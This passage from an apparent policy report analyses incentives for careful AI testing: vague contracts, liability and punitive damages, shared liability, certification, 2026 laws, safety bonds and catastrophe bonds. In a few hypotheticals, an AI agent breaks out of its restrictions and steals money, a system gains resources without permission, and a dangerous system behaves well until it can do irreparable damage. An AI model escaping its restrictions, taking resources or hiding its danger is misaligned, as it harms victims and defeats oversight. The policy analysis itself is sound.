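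In one of their examples, the agent can do the full work or take either of two shortcuts. Results A and B are each worth 2 to the payer.

| Action | Cost to the agent | No useful result | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work | 0.75 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| First shortcut | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second shortcut | 0.25 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The best ordinary contract pays 1 for either result and leaves the payer with 1. The vague contract pays 1.5 for only one of the results and doesn't specify which. Full work earns 0.75 on average whichever result is rewarded, which just covers its cost. Each shortcut might earn nothing, so the agent avoids both, and the payer keeps 1.25. A safety contract could similarly leave unspecified whether payment will depend on resistance to cyber misuse or on the quality of medical advice, to discourage a developer from testing only one of them.

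Keeping the contract vague fails if the agent can randomise. An agent that tosses a coin between the two shortcuts earns 0.375 on average whichever rule applies, at a cost of 0.25. Its profit is 0.125, whereas full work only breaks even. Dütting and colleagues prove that once the agent can mix actions, vagueness never benefits the payer. A developer with many similar systems could do much the same by using one shortcut on half of them and the other on the rest.

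Vagueness has no advantage in the running example either, because the developer has only two choices. With *n* possible actions and no result that harms the payer, the best vague contract is worth at most *n* − 1 times as much to the payer as the best ordinary one. If some results are harmful, the advantage has no upper limit. But in the example that demonstrates this, the vague contract pays the agent only after one of two harmful results. A regulator could not defend paying a bonus for failure, and a rule that better results must never earn less than worse ones would forbid it.

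Under some contracts, the payer gains nothing by being vague about the terms. Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds for a class of contracts exactly when, for any two in the class, one pays at least as much as the other after every result. Paying a fixed percentage of a non-negative benefit satisfies this condition. So does a fixed price minus a forfeit, if only the size of the forfeit is uncertain. A customer therefore cannot get a developer to take more care for less money by being vague about the size of the forfeit.

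Vague contracts can also be hard to design. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) shows that using one fewer payment rule than the best vague contract can halve the payer's gain. Limiting the number of rules can also make the best contract impractical to compute.

### The assumptions compared

| Scheme | Aim | What it assumes about preferences | Reasoning required |
|---|---|---|---|
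| $500m forfeit | Effort | Developer compares average money using the true odds | Compare two actions |
| Flat payment plus bonus | Effort | Agent may act only when all plausible odds agree | Compare actions across the plausible odds |
| Deliberately vague contract | Effort | Agent judges by the worst payment rule and cannot randomise | Compare actions under every rule |
| Brier penalty | Reports | Developer compares average money and cares only about the penalty | Choose one number |
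| Licence based on later results | Entry | Provider compares average payoffs and knows its own odds | Choose a licence or stay out |
| Bet on a later outcome | Reports | Developer compares average money, with one belief or a narrow range | Choose from a menu |
| Matsushima, full verification | Reports | Preferences are continuous, and more money is better | One round for each numbered report |
| Matsushima, partial verification | Reports | Expected utility is unnecessary | Use other participants' reports, then the numbered lists |
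| Two-round reporting | Reports | One participant slightly prefers honesty, and the other fears a large fine | Two rounds |
| Behavioural implementation | Reports | Choices can be inconsistent, but the designer must know them | Choose well from a menu in every state |

The forfeit needs almost no strategic reasoning, because the developer does not have to predict what anyone else will do, but its size depends on how the developer perceives risk. Matsushima's mechanism works for many attitudes to risk but requires several companies to reason alike. A regulator that doubts its developers' judgment about rare events could combine the forfeit with inspections, which make the penalty less rare.

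### How companies respond to sanctions

Evidence from real companies supports the theory only weakly. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of whether laws, inspections and punishments reduce corporate offending. It calculated 25 average effects, separated by kind of policy, offender and study design. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

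The results for whole companies are the most relevant to the question of a forfeit. In the table, positive numbers mean less offending. Correlations run from −1 to 1, while differences between groups are measured in standard deviations, so the two cannot be compared directly. All these results come from studies that observed companies at one point in time.

| Policy | Studies averaged | Measure | Average effect | Significant? |
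|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | Difference | 0.02 | Marginally |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference | 0.20 | No |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 8 | Difference | 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 | No |
| Several types combined | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 | Yes |

Inspections mainly affect the chance of being caught, while punitive sanctions relate more closely to the size of the penalty. The review cannot settle which of these companies respond to more. Regulatory policy had a large effect in eight studies, which might suggest that the chance of being caught matters more, but the 18 correlational studies found no such effect, and regulatory policy also includes changes such as deregulation. The most consistent result is for combined policies, though a correlation of 0.11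 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

Simpson and colleagues warn that most of their averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and that many of these studies cannot separate cause from effect. For example, a regulator may inspect a company more often because it offends more, which would make inspections appear to increase offending. Older studies and those without experiments or statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages.

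A follow-up by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), *What Works?*, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single policies, only regulatory policy significantly reduced company offending, and even that result varied with the type of study and measure. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the number of useful studies the review had found but accepted that most of its tests had limits.

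Research on crime in general gives more reason to expect some deterrence. *What Deters Crime?* describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies that, on the whole, suggested that legal sanctions have some effect. Criminologists often find that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, as one would expect if some offenders ignored small risks. But most of that research concerns individuals, and a company with lawyers and risk managers may calculate more carefully.

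None of this evidence tests the effect of a $500m forfeit. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. A company facing a 5% chance of a $1m fine may be rational to ignore it. Weak deterrence under such penalties does not show that companies would ignore a stake hundreds of times larger.

A forfeit also has to influence the employees who do the testing. Dicks and Fulghieri (2024), in *Uncertainty, Contracting, and Beliefs in Organizations*, model a headquarters that pays division managers for effort when the odds are unclear. The uncertainty leads headquarters and managers to disagree about the prospects, which makes effort more expensive to reward. Headquarters can reduce the disagreement by designing pay that protects managers against some of the uncertainty, and the model helps explain why companies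 often pay in shares. In an AI company, shares would make the head of testing bear part of any forfeit, but would also give them part of the profits from an early release.

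## Legal liability as a payment made after harm

A contract can impose a forfeit only on a developer that signed it, and most victims of an AI failure will never have dealt with the developer. Liability law works like a contract that covers them without negotiation, requiring whoever causes certain kinds of harm to compensate the victim. Like a forfeit, the payment depends on a safety outcome, but a court sets the amount afterwards to match the loss. Victims also do much of the verification, because they have to bring the case.

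Lawsuits are useful after AI failures because a court can order a developer to hand over its records. In both of the 2026 OpenAI incidents, the evidence that identified the company was in its own logs. But people who do not know that an AI system harmed them will not sue, and cases can take years. Under full liability, the hypothetical developer would pay the whole $5bn whenever a court held it responsible. Careful testing would then be worth its $40m cost even if courts did so after only one failure in ten.

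### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it also took less care than the law requires. A court has to verify the harm and its cause under either rule, but under negligence it also has to judge the developer's hidden effort.

If the developer can pay in full and courts make no mistakes, both rules lead it to test carefully.

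| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | Harm, and that the system caused it | Harm, cause and lack of care |
| Developer's expected gain with careful testing | $760m | $860m |
| Developer's expected gain with hasty testing | $400m | $400m |
| Who bears the loss if a carefully tested system fails | Developer | Victims |
| Least the developer must have to lose before it takes care | $500m | $400m |

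The last row differs because careful testing removes all liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only lowers the chance of paying from 10% to 2%. This advantage depends on accurate courts. If courts recognised only half of the hasty developers before them, the developer would need $800m at stake. The advantage also disappears if courts excuse failures that careful testing would not have prevented. A hasty developer would then pay for only eight of every ten failures, which brings the amount needed at stake back to $500m.

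The liability rule also affects whether a developer releases a system. Suppose careful testing shows that a system has a 25% risk. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $1.25bn for a release worth $900m, so it would not release the system. Under negligence, it could release the system and owe nothing, unless a court found the release itself careless.

Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving a defect can still be difficult for an AI system, because there is no agreed list of outputs that count as defects.

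Courts may also have to divide responsibility among the companies in a supply chain. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, considers a model that one company builds, a second adapts and a third sells. In most US states, he says, a victim can collect the whole award from any company that is liable, and that company can then sue the others for their shares. Other states let the victim collect from each company only its own share. The first approach protects victims better when one of the companies has no money.

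### Companies that cannot pay

A judgment-proof company cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, so damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in his 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose the hypothetical developer has only $300m to lose, because it has spent the rest of its money or paid it to investors. If a court awards $5bn, the developer will still lose at most $300m.

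Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment is $30m after hasty testing and $6m after careful testing. Careful testing avoids $24m in expected liability but costs $40m, so the developer tests hastily. A negligence rule gives a slightly stronger incentive, as Shavell found in general, because a careful developer would avoid the whole $30m, but that is still less than the $40m cost. Raising the award to $50bn would change nothing under either rule.

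Some precautions are worthwhile for a developer only if it has much more than $500m to lose. Under strict liability, the extra $15m round of testing that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% is worthwhile only for a developer with at least $1.5bn to lose. A rich parent company could also choose to limit its losses by releasing a risky system through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, unless the law let victims pursue the parent.

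Every company is judgment-proof for the largest harms, meaning that it could not pay the full damages. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125bn for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16tn for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Suppose a developer with $100bn could spend $40m to lower the chance of a $16tn disaster by one in 10,000. The precaution would prevent $1.6bn of expected harm, but it would save the developer only $10m in expected liability.

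Some disasters would also leave no court to hear the case. Weil's category of "practically non-compensable" harms includes human extinction, the collapse of the legal system and any loss too large for a company or its insurer to cover. He puts the current limit of insurance policies at about $10bn. Filan calculates that such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths, at the roughly $10m that US regulators assign to a life.

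### Punitive damages for smaller failures

Weil proposes charging developers for these risks when a smaller failure reveals them. Ordinary damages compensate the victim for the actual loss. Punitive damages are an extra award, which courts now use mainly to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to make a developer pay for the much larger disaster that its decisions risked but did not cause.

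The calculation starts with the uninsurable risk, which is the probability of each uninsurable harm multiplied by its size. The court then spreads that sum over the cases it can actually hear. In the simplest version, with only one kind of smaller failure, the developer pays for the whole risk on average if:

punitive damages = (chance of disaster × harm from disaster) / chance of the smaller failure

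Suppose the hastily tested system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10tn disaster, as well as its 10% chance of a $5bn failure. The expected harm from the uninsurable disaster is $1bn, so the punitive damages are $1bn/0.10 = $10bn. After a $5bn failure, the developer owes $15bn in total. If careful testing makes both events five times less likely, the punitive damages are still $10bn, but the developer's chance of owing them falls from 10% to 2%.

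| | Careful testing | Hasty testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $5bn failure | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of the $10tn disaster | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected compensatory damages | $100m | $500m |
| Expected punitive damages | $200m | $1bn |
| Expected total | $300m | $1.5bn |

The developer's benefit from careful testing rises from $400m to $1.2bn. In this example, the same tests reduce both risks. Weil would put more of the punitive damages on failures whose prevention also reduces the risk of disaster. If an AI agent broke out of its restrictions and stole money, the measures that would have stopped it might also prevent a disaster. Preventing a chatbot from giving wrong tax advice probably would not, so a court should add little or nothing in punitive damages for that mistake.

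Weil also wants strict liability for training and deploying advanced systems, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He argues that these activities are abnormally dangerous, a category that judges already apply to activities such as blasting. Current US law is further from his proposal on punitive damages, which require malice or recklessness and which the Constitution limits in proportion to the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The $10bn in the example is only twice the compensation, but it would be 200 times the compensation if the warning had been a $50m failure.

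### Can a jury estimate the risk of a disaster?

Nobody can check an estimate of a one in 10,000 risk against a record of past disasters. In the interview with Filan, Weil illustrates his proposal with a system that could have caused either of two disasters: a million deaths, with a probability of 0.01%, or human extinction, with a probability of one in a million. With a world population of eight billion, that is 8,100 expected deaths, or $81bn at $10m per death. The chance of extinction accounts for almost 99% of the total. If a jury put that chance at one in ten million instead, the total would fall to $9bn.

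Weil expects opposing experts to testify and juries to choose a number, as they already do for pain and suffering. Juries would have to decide what the developer should have believed when it released the system, and how the system failed would be some evidence of that. He argues that juries need not be precise as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the award it expects.

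That reply works for random errors if the developer can pay every possible award. Suppose half of juries would set punitive damages at $2bn and half at $18bn. The average award is the correct $10bn, but a developer with only $10bn left after compensating the victims would pay $6bn on average, because it cannot pay the larger award in full. Shared errors are also harder to rule out than random ones. If most experts underestimate the chance of extinction, most juries will too.

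A more serious problem is that warnings are rare. The formula divides by the chance of a smaller failure, so the rarer these failures are, the larger the awards must be.

| Chance of a smaller failure | Punitive damages for $1bn of uninsurable risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10bn |
| 1% | $100bn |
| 0.1% | $1tn |

An award of $1tn would bankrupt almost any developer, so most of it would add no deterrence. If a dangerous system behaved well until it could do irreparable damage, there would be no earlier, smaller failure for a court to award damages for. The proposal therefore works best for risks that produce frequent, moderate failures before any irreparable damage.

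Weil favours liability mainly because it does not require the government to know which precautions would make a system safe. A developer that expected to pay for the risk might decide on its own to wait six months for better safety tools. Weil does not want courts to be the only safeguard, and he accepts that specific safety rules may help too, provided the laws creating them say clearly that they do not replace liability.

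### Making other developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers together cover any damages from a catastrophe that the responsible company cannot pay. The proposal is modeled on US insurance guaranty associations, in which the remaining insurers help pay claims against one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could approximate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

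In the running example, the developer would pay $300m after a failure and its competitors the other $4.7bn. Careful testing would still save the developer only $24m on average, but it would save the competitors $376m, so they would have a strong reason to demand it. If five competitors split their liability equally, each would save about $75m and could profitably pay for the $40m of testing by itself. With ten, each would save less than $40m, so they would have to share the cost, and each might wait for the others to pay.

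The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take less care if its competitors will pay for its failures. Friedman answers that competitors could start paying only after the responsible company had exhausted its own money. Under that rule, the developer in the example loses as much as it would under ordinary liability. If competitors started paying once damages passed $200m, careful testing would save the developer $16m instead of $24m. Friedman considers having competitors pay earlier because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less careful company. Requiring the developer to repay its competitors over time would restore some of its incentive to take care.

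Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Competitors would be better placed to bear that cost, because they understand the technology and can put pressure on each other. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools that make everyone's systems safer. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

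The effect of this pressure would depend on what competitors can see. They can interpret test results better than a regulator can, but they are also the companies a developer most wants to hide its methods from. The formula for the shares does not solve this problem, because it is based on size, and a large developer would pay the same share whether its testing was careful or hasty. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also needs courts that regularly hold developers liable. A disaster that cost $16tn would probably be more than the whole industry could pay for.

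### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to have a private body check that they meet a heightened standard of care. Those that met it would be protected from tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breaches of contract) when customers misuse their systems. The government would authorise and oversee several such bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that private bodies could try different approaches.

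The exchange replaces a payment for harm with a check on effort. It resembles negligence, except that a private certifier, rather than a court, judges the developer, and does so before any harm occurs. Companies with little to lose have little reason to take part. Suppose all failures come from misuse and certification requires the $40m of careful testing. The developer with $300m to lose would expect to pay only $30m if it tested hastily without a certificate, so it would not seek certification.

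California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a broader version of the exchange. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers of certified systems a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) warned that developers would have little economic reason to do more than certification required. In the running example, the extra $15m round of testing is worth $50m to a developer that must pay for all harm, but nothing to one that is fully protected.

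The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards to attract customers. In its example, a company puts certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car had killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

Ball's version addresses part of this criticism. His protection covers only misuse by customers, so a developer would remain liable for other failures. He also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers. But misuse may cause some of the worst harms, and developers can reduce it, for example by strengthening a model's refusals and watching for suspicious requests. The exchange improves safety only if certifiers judge those precautions better than courts would and keep updating their standards as attackers learn.

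The bill's author agreed to weaken the protection so that courts would presume the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but victims could challenge that presumption with evidence. The legislature later dropped the presumption too, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

### The law in December 2026

Of the main new laws in Europe and the United States, only the EU's Product Liability Directive makes developers pay for harm. It imposes liability regardless of fault and covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December, so a system released in November falls under the old ones.

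A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point and leave the manufacturer to disprove it. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in a form that outsiders can understand. These rules should help people harmed by AI systems whose workings only the developer can examine.

The Directive compensates only individuals, and not for damage to property they use exclusively for work, so companies could not use it to recover losses from a cyberattack. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability if they prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Reed Smith notes that countries may depart from this defence, and that Finland will continue to exclude it. Where the defence applies, a developer may owe nothing for a new kind of AI failure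 that no existing test could have found.

The EU's AI Act instead punishes breaches of duty, whether or not harm occurs. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, or if they obstruct the Commission, for instance by refusing access to a model. For a company with a turnover of about $17bn, the maximum is roughly $500m. If hasty testing broke the rules and always brought the maximum fine when discovered, an 8% chance of discovery would make the $40m of careful testing worthwhile.

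California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator McNerney's office. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no fines for developers and does not require them to be audited. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent auditors. The law has a small effect on liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive, so a careful developer can use it as evidence and still lose to the victim.

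Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The state can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Violations include making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical incident and failing to follow the company's own framework.

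The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum penalties for similar breaches but does not require an annual audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers originally set the limits at $10m and $30m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| Law | What triggers a payment | Maximum | Outcome or breach of duty? |
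|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm to an individual from a defective product | The recoverable loss | Outcome |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the Act's rules or obstructing the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Breach |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | None | Neither |
| Illinois SB 315 | Failing to publish, report, audit or follow the framework | $1m, then $3m per violation | Breach |
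| New York RAISE Act | Failing to publish, report or follow the framework | $1m, then $3m per violation | Breach |

The state penalties are too small to give developers much reason to take care. Even if Illinois were certain to discover hasty testing, a developer would not spend $40m to avoid a $1m penalty, although a court might find several violations and raise the total. Developers also write their own frameworks and can be fined for skipping tests they promised, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The Illinois audits may expose weak practices, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the Act.

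The Illinois law also forbids making payment for an audit depend on its results, so a developer cannot buy a favourable report. But if a similar rule covered risk forecasts, a developer could not offer an evaluator the bet described earlier, which paid $3m for reporting a 2% risk and charged $50m if the system failed. A regulator might then have to fund such bets itself.

The Illinois and New York laws give victims no new right to sue but leave existing rights in place, as Weil recommends. Suppose a frontier model carried out a cyberattack that did $1bn of damage. If the developer had published the required documents, followed its framework and reported the attack within 72 hours, it would owe no penalty under either law. The victims would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law and could collect only what the developer could pay.

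## Safety bonds, catastrophe bonds and compulsory insurance

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount the developer can pay, and its money may be gone by the time a failure is discovered. A regulator can avoid this by requiring someone to commit the money before release. The developer can deposit its own cash, or it can pay a surety, outside investors or an insurer to commit theirs.

| Instrument | Who commits the money | What triggers payment | Who receives it | What happens if nothing triggers it | Who bears the loss |
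|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | Developer | A verified failure | Regulator or victims | The developer gets its cash back | Developer |
| Surety bond | Surety, for a fee | A verified failure | Regulator or victims | The surety's promise ends | Developer, then the surety if the developer cannot repay it |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, for a coupon | An event defined in the bond | Victims, directly or through the developer | Investors get their principal back | Investors |
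| Liability insurance | Insurer, for a premium | A valid claim | Victims | The insurer keeps the premium | Insurer, above any deductible |

A developer that passes the whole loss to someone else has no financial reason to prevent it unless the price of passing it on depends on how carefully the developer tests.

### A $500m bond held for three years

Under ordinary liability, a developer with only $300m to lose tested hastily, because careful testing cost $40m and would have reduced its expected losses by only $24m. Suppose the regulator requires the developer to lodge a $500m safety bond before release, and its shareholders contribute the missing $200m. A verified serious failure within three years would cost the shareholders the whole $500m. Like the $500m forfeit, the bond makes careful testing worth its $40m cost, which restores the incentive that limited assets had removed.

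After a failure, the regulator could pass the bond to the victims. They would recover only a tenth of the $5bn, but they would not have to compete with the company's other creditors for that tenth. If three years pass without a failure, the regulator returns the bond once the period for late claims ends.

The bond costs money even if nothing goes wrong. If the developer's investors require a return five percentage points higher than the deposit earns, tying up $500m costs $25m a year, or $75m over three years. Because of the three-year delay, the bond would have to be about $579m to make care worth the full $40m.

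A developer with a release worth $900m can afford the $75m cost of a $500m bond. A start-up might have a release worth $200m and investors who require a return 15 percentage points above what the deposit earns. The same bond would cost the start-up $225m, so it would not release the system. Society would lose the $60m net benefit of a carefully tested release, which is its $200m value minus $40m for testing and $100m of expected harm.

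Regulators can reduce this burden by requiring smaller bonds from safer companies. Utah now does this for oil and gas wells, which companies have to plug when production ends. According to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), the state requires higher bonds from companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells, while lower-risk operators can continue to pay lower rates. An AI regulator could similarly require a smaller bond for a system with few permissions. A discount for small companies as such would be harder to justify, because a small company's system can do as much damage as a large one's.

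### Cash or a surety's guarantee

A developer can tie up less cash by buying a surety bond, which Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) describes as a binding contract in which a third-party company takes responsibility for the debt. Unlike an insurer, a surety normally expects its customer to repay whatever it pays out. Texas oil and gas companies can choose between a bond, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) and a cash deposit under Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code.

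Suppose a surety guarantees the $500m for the developer with $300m. After a failure, the surety pays the regulator, recovers $300m from the developer and loses the other $200m. Its expected loss is $20m if the developer tests hastily and $4m if it tests carefully. The surety could therefore profitably spend up to $16m on monitoring that ensured careful testing.

If the surety can see how the developer tests, it can charge a careful developer $16m less. The developer also saves $24m on its own expected losses, so careful testing saves it $40m in total, the same as under the cash bond. If the surety charges everyone the same fee, careful testing saves the developer only the $24m, and it tests hastily. A surety that demanded the full $500m as collateral would have no reason to monitor, and the developer would be no better off than with a cash bond.

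Sureties can also refuse to sell. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) reports that one oil company tried several times to buy a $25,000 surety bond, found no seller, and had to post the full amount in cash. Wyoming has since set up a bonding pool, partly because such bonds had become hard to obtain. Frontier AI developers would seek guarantees thousands of times larger, against risks that nobody has measured well.

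### What bonds did in the Texas oil fields

Some of the best evidence on compulsory bonds comes from Texas, where small oil companies could abandon wells, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. In June 2001 the legislature required every operator to provide financial security. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses state records to study the effects of this requirement.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose their own deadlines. For a year, some companies had bonds while similar ones did not yet need them, so Boomhower could compare the two groups' output in the same month.

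The requirement drove many small companies out of the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of companies that left in each year, counted from March to February:

| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
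| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All companies | 9.2% | 14.9% |

Boomhower attributes an increase of about five to seven percentage points to the bonds, after allowing for oil prices and other trends. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of companies when they became bonded. Companies also sold many of their leases, and most of the lost production moved to larger operators with better environmental records.

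Environmental damage fell sharply. Companies that left the industry after the change abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for changes that affected both states. The blowout figures are weaker evidence about bonded companies than the other figures because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators.

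According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), bonds improved safety partly by driving out the small drillers with the worst records, because insurers based premiums on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for damage. An AI bond might also push out weak developers, but insurers would find them harder to identify, because three years without a serious failure is little evidence of a developer's care. It is also unclear whether the largest AI developers are the safest.

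The bonds did not solve the problem permanently, either. According to Oil & Gas Watch, Texas had over 12,000 orphaned wells (wells with no known or solvent owner) by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. A campaigner it quotes blames the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies and rules that let owners postpone plugging indefinitely. An AI developer could likewise sell an ageing system to a company with no assets, so a regulator should keep the original bond until the new owner has posted its own.

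### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond brings in money from investors who have no connection with the developer. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes a version for AI:

1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond.
2. Investors pay in the principal, and the vehicle keeps it in safe assets.
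3. The developer pays the investors a regular coupon, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a trigger defined in advance occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the principal to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
5. If the bond reaches its end without a trigger, the investors get their principal back.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of the principal a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want an extra return of four to six times that, so the coupon would be 10–14%. The developer would pay $50m–$70m a year for $500m of cover. A cash bond of the same size would cost it $25m a year, plus about $10m in expected forfeits over the three years if it tested carefully. The catastrophe bond costs more because investors take the loss.

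Their first market would be small. If five leading developers each paid about $10m a year in coupons, the bonds would provide $350m–$500m of cover in total, at most a tenth of the harm in the running example. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3bn–$5bn within years, but that depends on regulation and on investors coming to trust the triggers. A major AI disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so many investors would lose money on the bonds and their other holdings at the same time. Some investors could offset this by betting against technology shares.

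### Who chooses the trigger

Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger for payment. Payment after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Payment after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain quantity of resources without permission, is faster, but the parties have to find events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Payment once industry-wide losses pass a threshold avoids disputes about which company was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over everyone. The parties could combine the first two by moving money into escrow after a measurable event and paying it out only once a court confirms liability.

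The AI risk bond, another design proposed in 2026, would let each developer define its own trigger before selling the bond. It is meant to cover the unpredictable behaviour of current systems as well as extreme catastrophes. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

| | AI catastrophe bond | AI risk bond |
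|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Court award, measurable event, industry-wide losses or a combination | An event that the developer defines |
| Price | Expected loss plus a surcharge based on a safety index | Market return, guided by auditors' ratings |
| Who bears the loss | Investors | Investors |
| Who receives the money | People with claims against the developer | Victims, directly from escrow |
| Proposed amount | $350m–$500m at first | Not specified |

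Supporters of letting developers choose the triggers argue that nobody can list every way an AI system might fail, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. They expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow or too vague. But a narrow trigger makes investors less likely to lose their money, so they have no reason to demand a higher return for it.

For example, suppose safe assets return 4% and investors care only about average returns. If the trigger has a 2% chance of wiping out their investment, they need a return of about 6.1%. If the developer narrows the trigger until the chance is 1%, they need only about 5.1%. The developer then pays less, investors are no worse off, and victims of any failure outside the trigger's definition get nothing. The same problem arises in the microeconomic model behind AI risk bonds, where investors prefer a trigger that only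 a more extreme disaster would meet. A regulator that wants the bonds to protect the public would therefore have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

### When a higher coupon changes conduct

A catastrophe bond makes developers careful only if investors can tell how careful a developer is and charge careful developers less. Suppose the hypothetical developer needs a $500m catastrophe bond. The developer's risk of failure, spread over three years, is about 0.7% a year with careful testing and 3.5% with hasty testing. If investors charge six times the expected loss, in line with Reti and Weil's estimate, the developer pays coupons of about $20m a year if it tests carefully and $104m a year if it tests hastily.

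That difference adds up to about $250m over three years, far more than the $40m cost of care. Even an index that detected only a sixth of it would be enough to make careful testing worthwhile. But if investors cannot tell careful testing from hasty testing, the developer pays the same coupon either way. Since the investors will also pay for a failure, the developer saves $40m by testing hastily.

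Reti and Weil would base part of the coupon on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. The index would combine evaluations from existing safety organisations, and developers would have to accept outside audits. It does not exist yet, and scoring developers would involve the same difficulties of judging hidden testing. A developer that learned which practices the index measured could concentrate on those and neglect others.

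The coupon has to adjust while the developer can still change its behaviour. A surcharge that rises after a poor audit gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. If the return is fixed for the life of the bond, the developer benefits from care taken before the sale, but from further care only when it sells its next bond.

The amounts also have to be large enough to make careful testing worthwhile. If poor safety practices doubled a developer's coupon from $10m to $20m a year, it would lose an extra $30m over three years, which is less than the $40m cost of careful testing. And if the bond were voluntary, a developer facing a high coupon could go without it. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a licence.

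### Why full insurance can make developers careless

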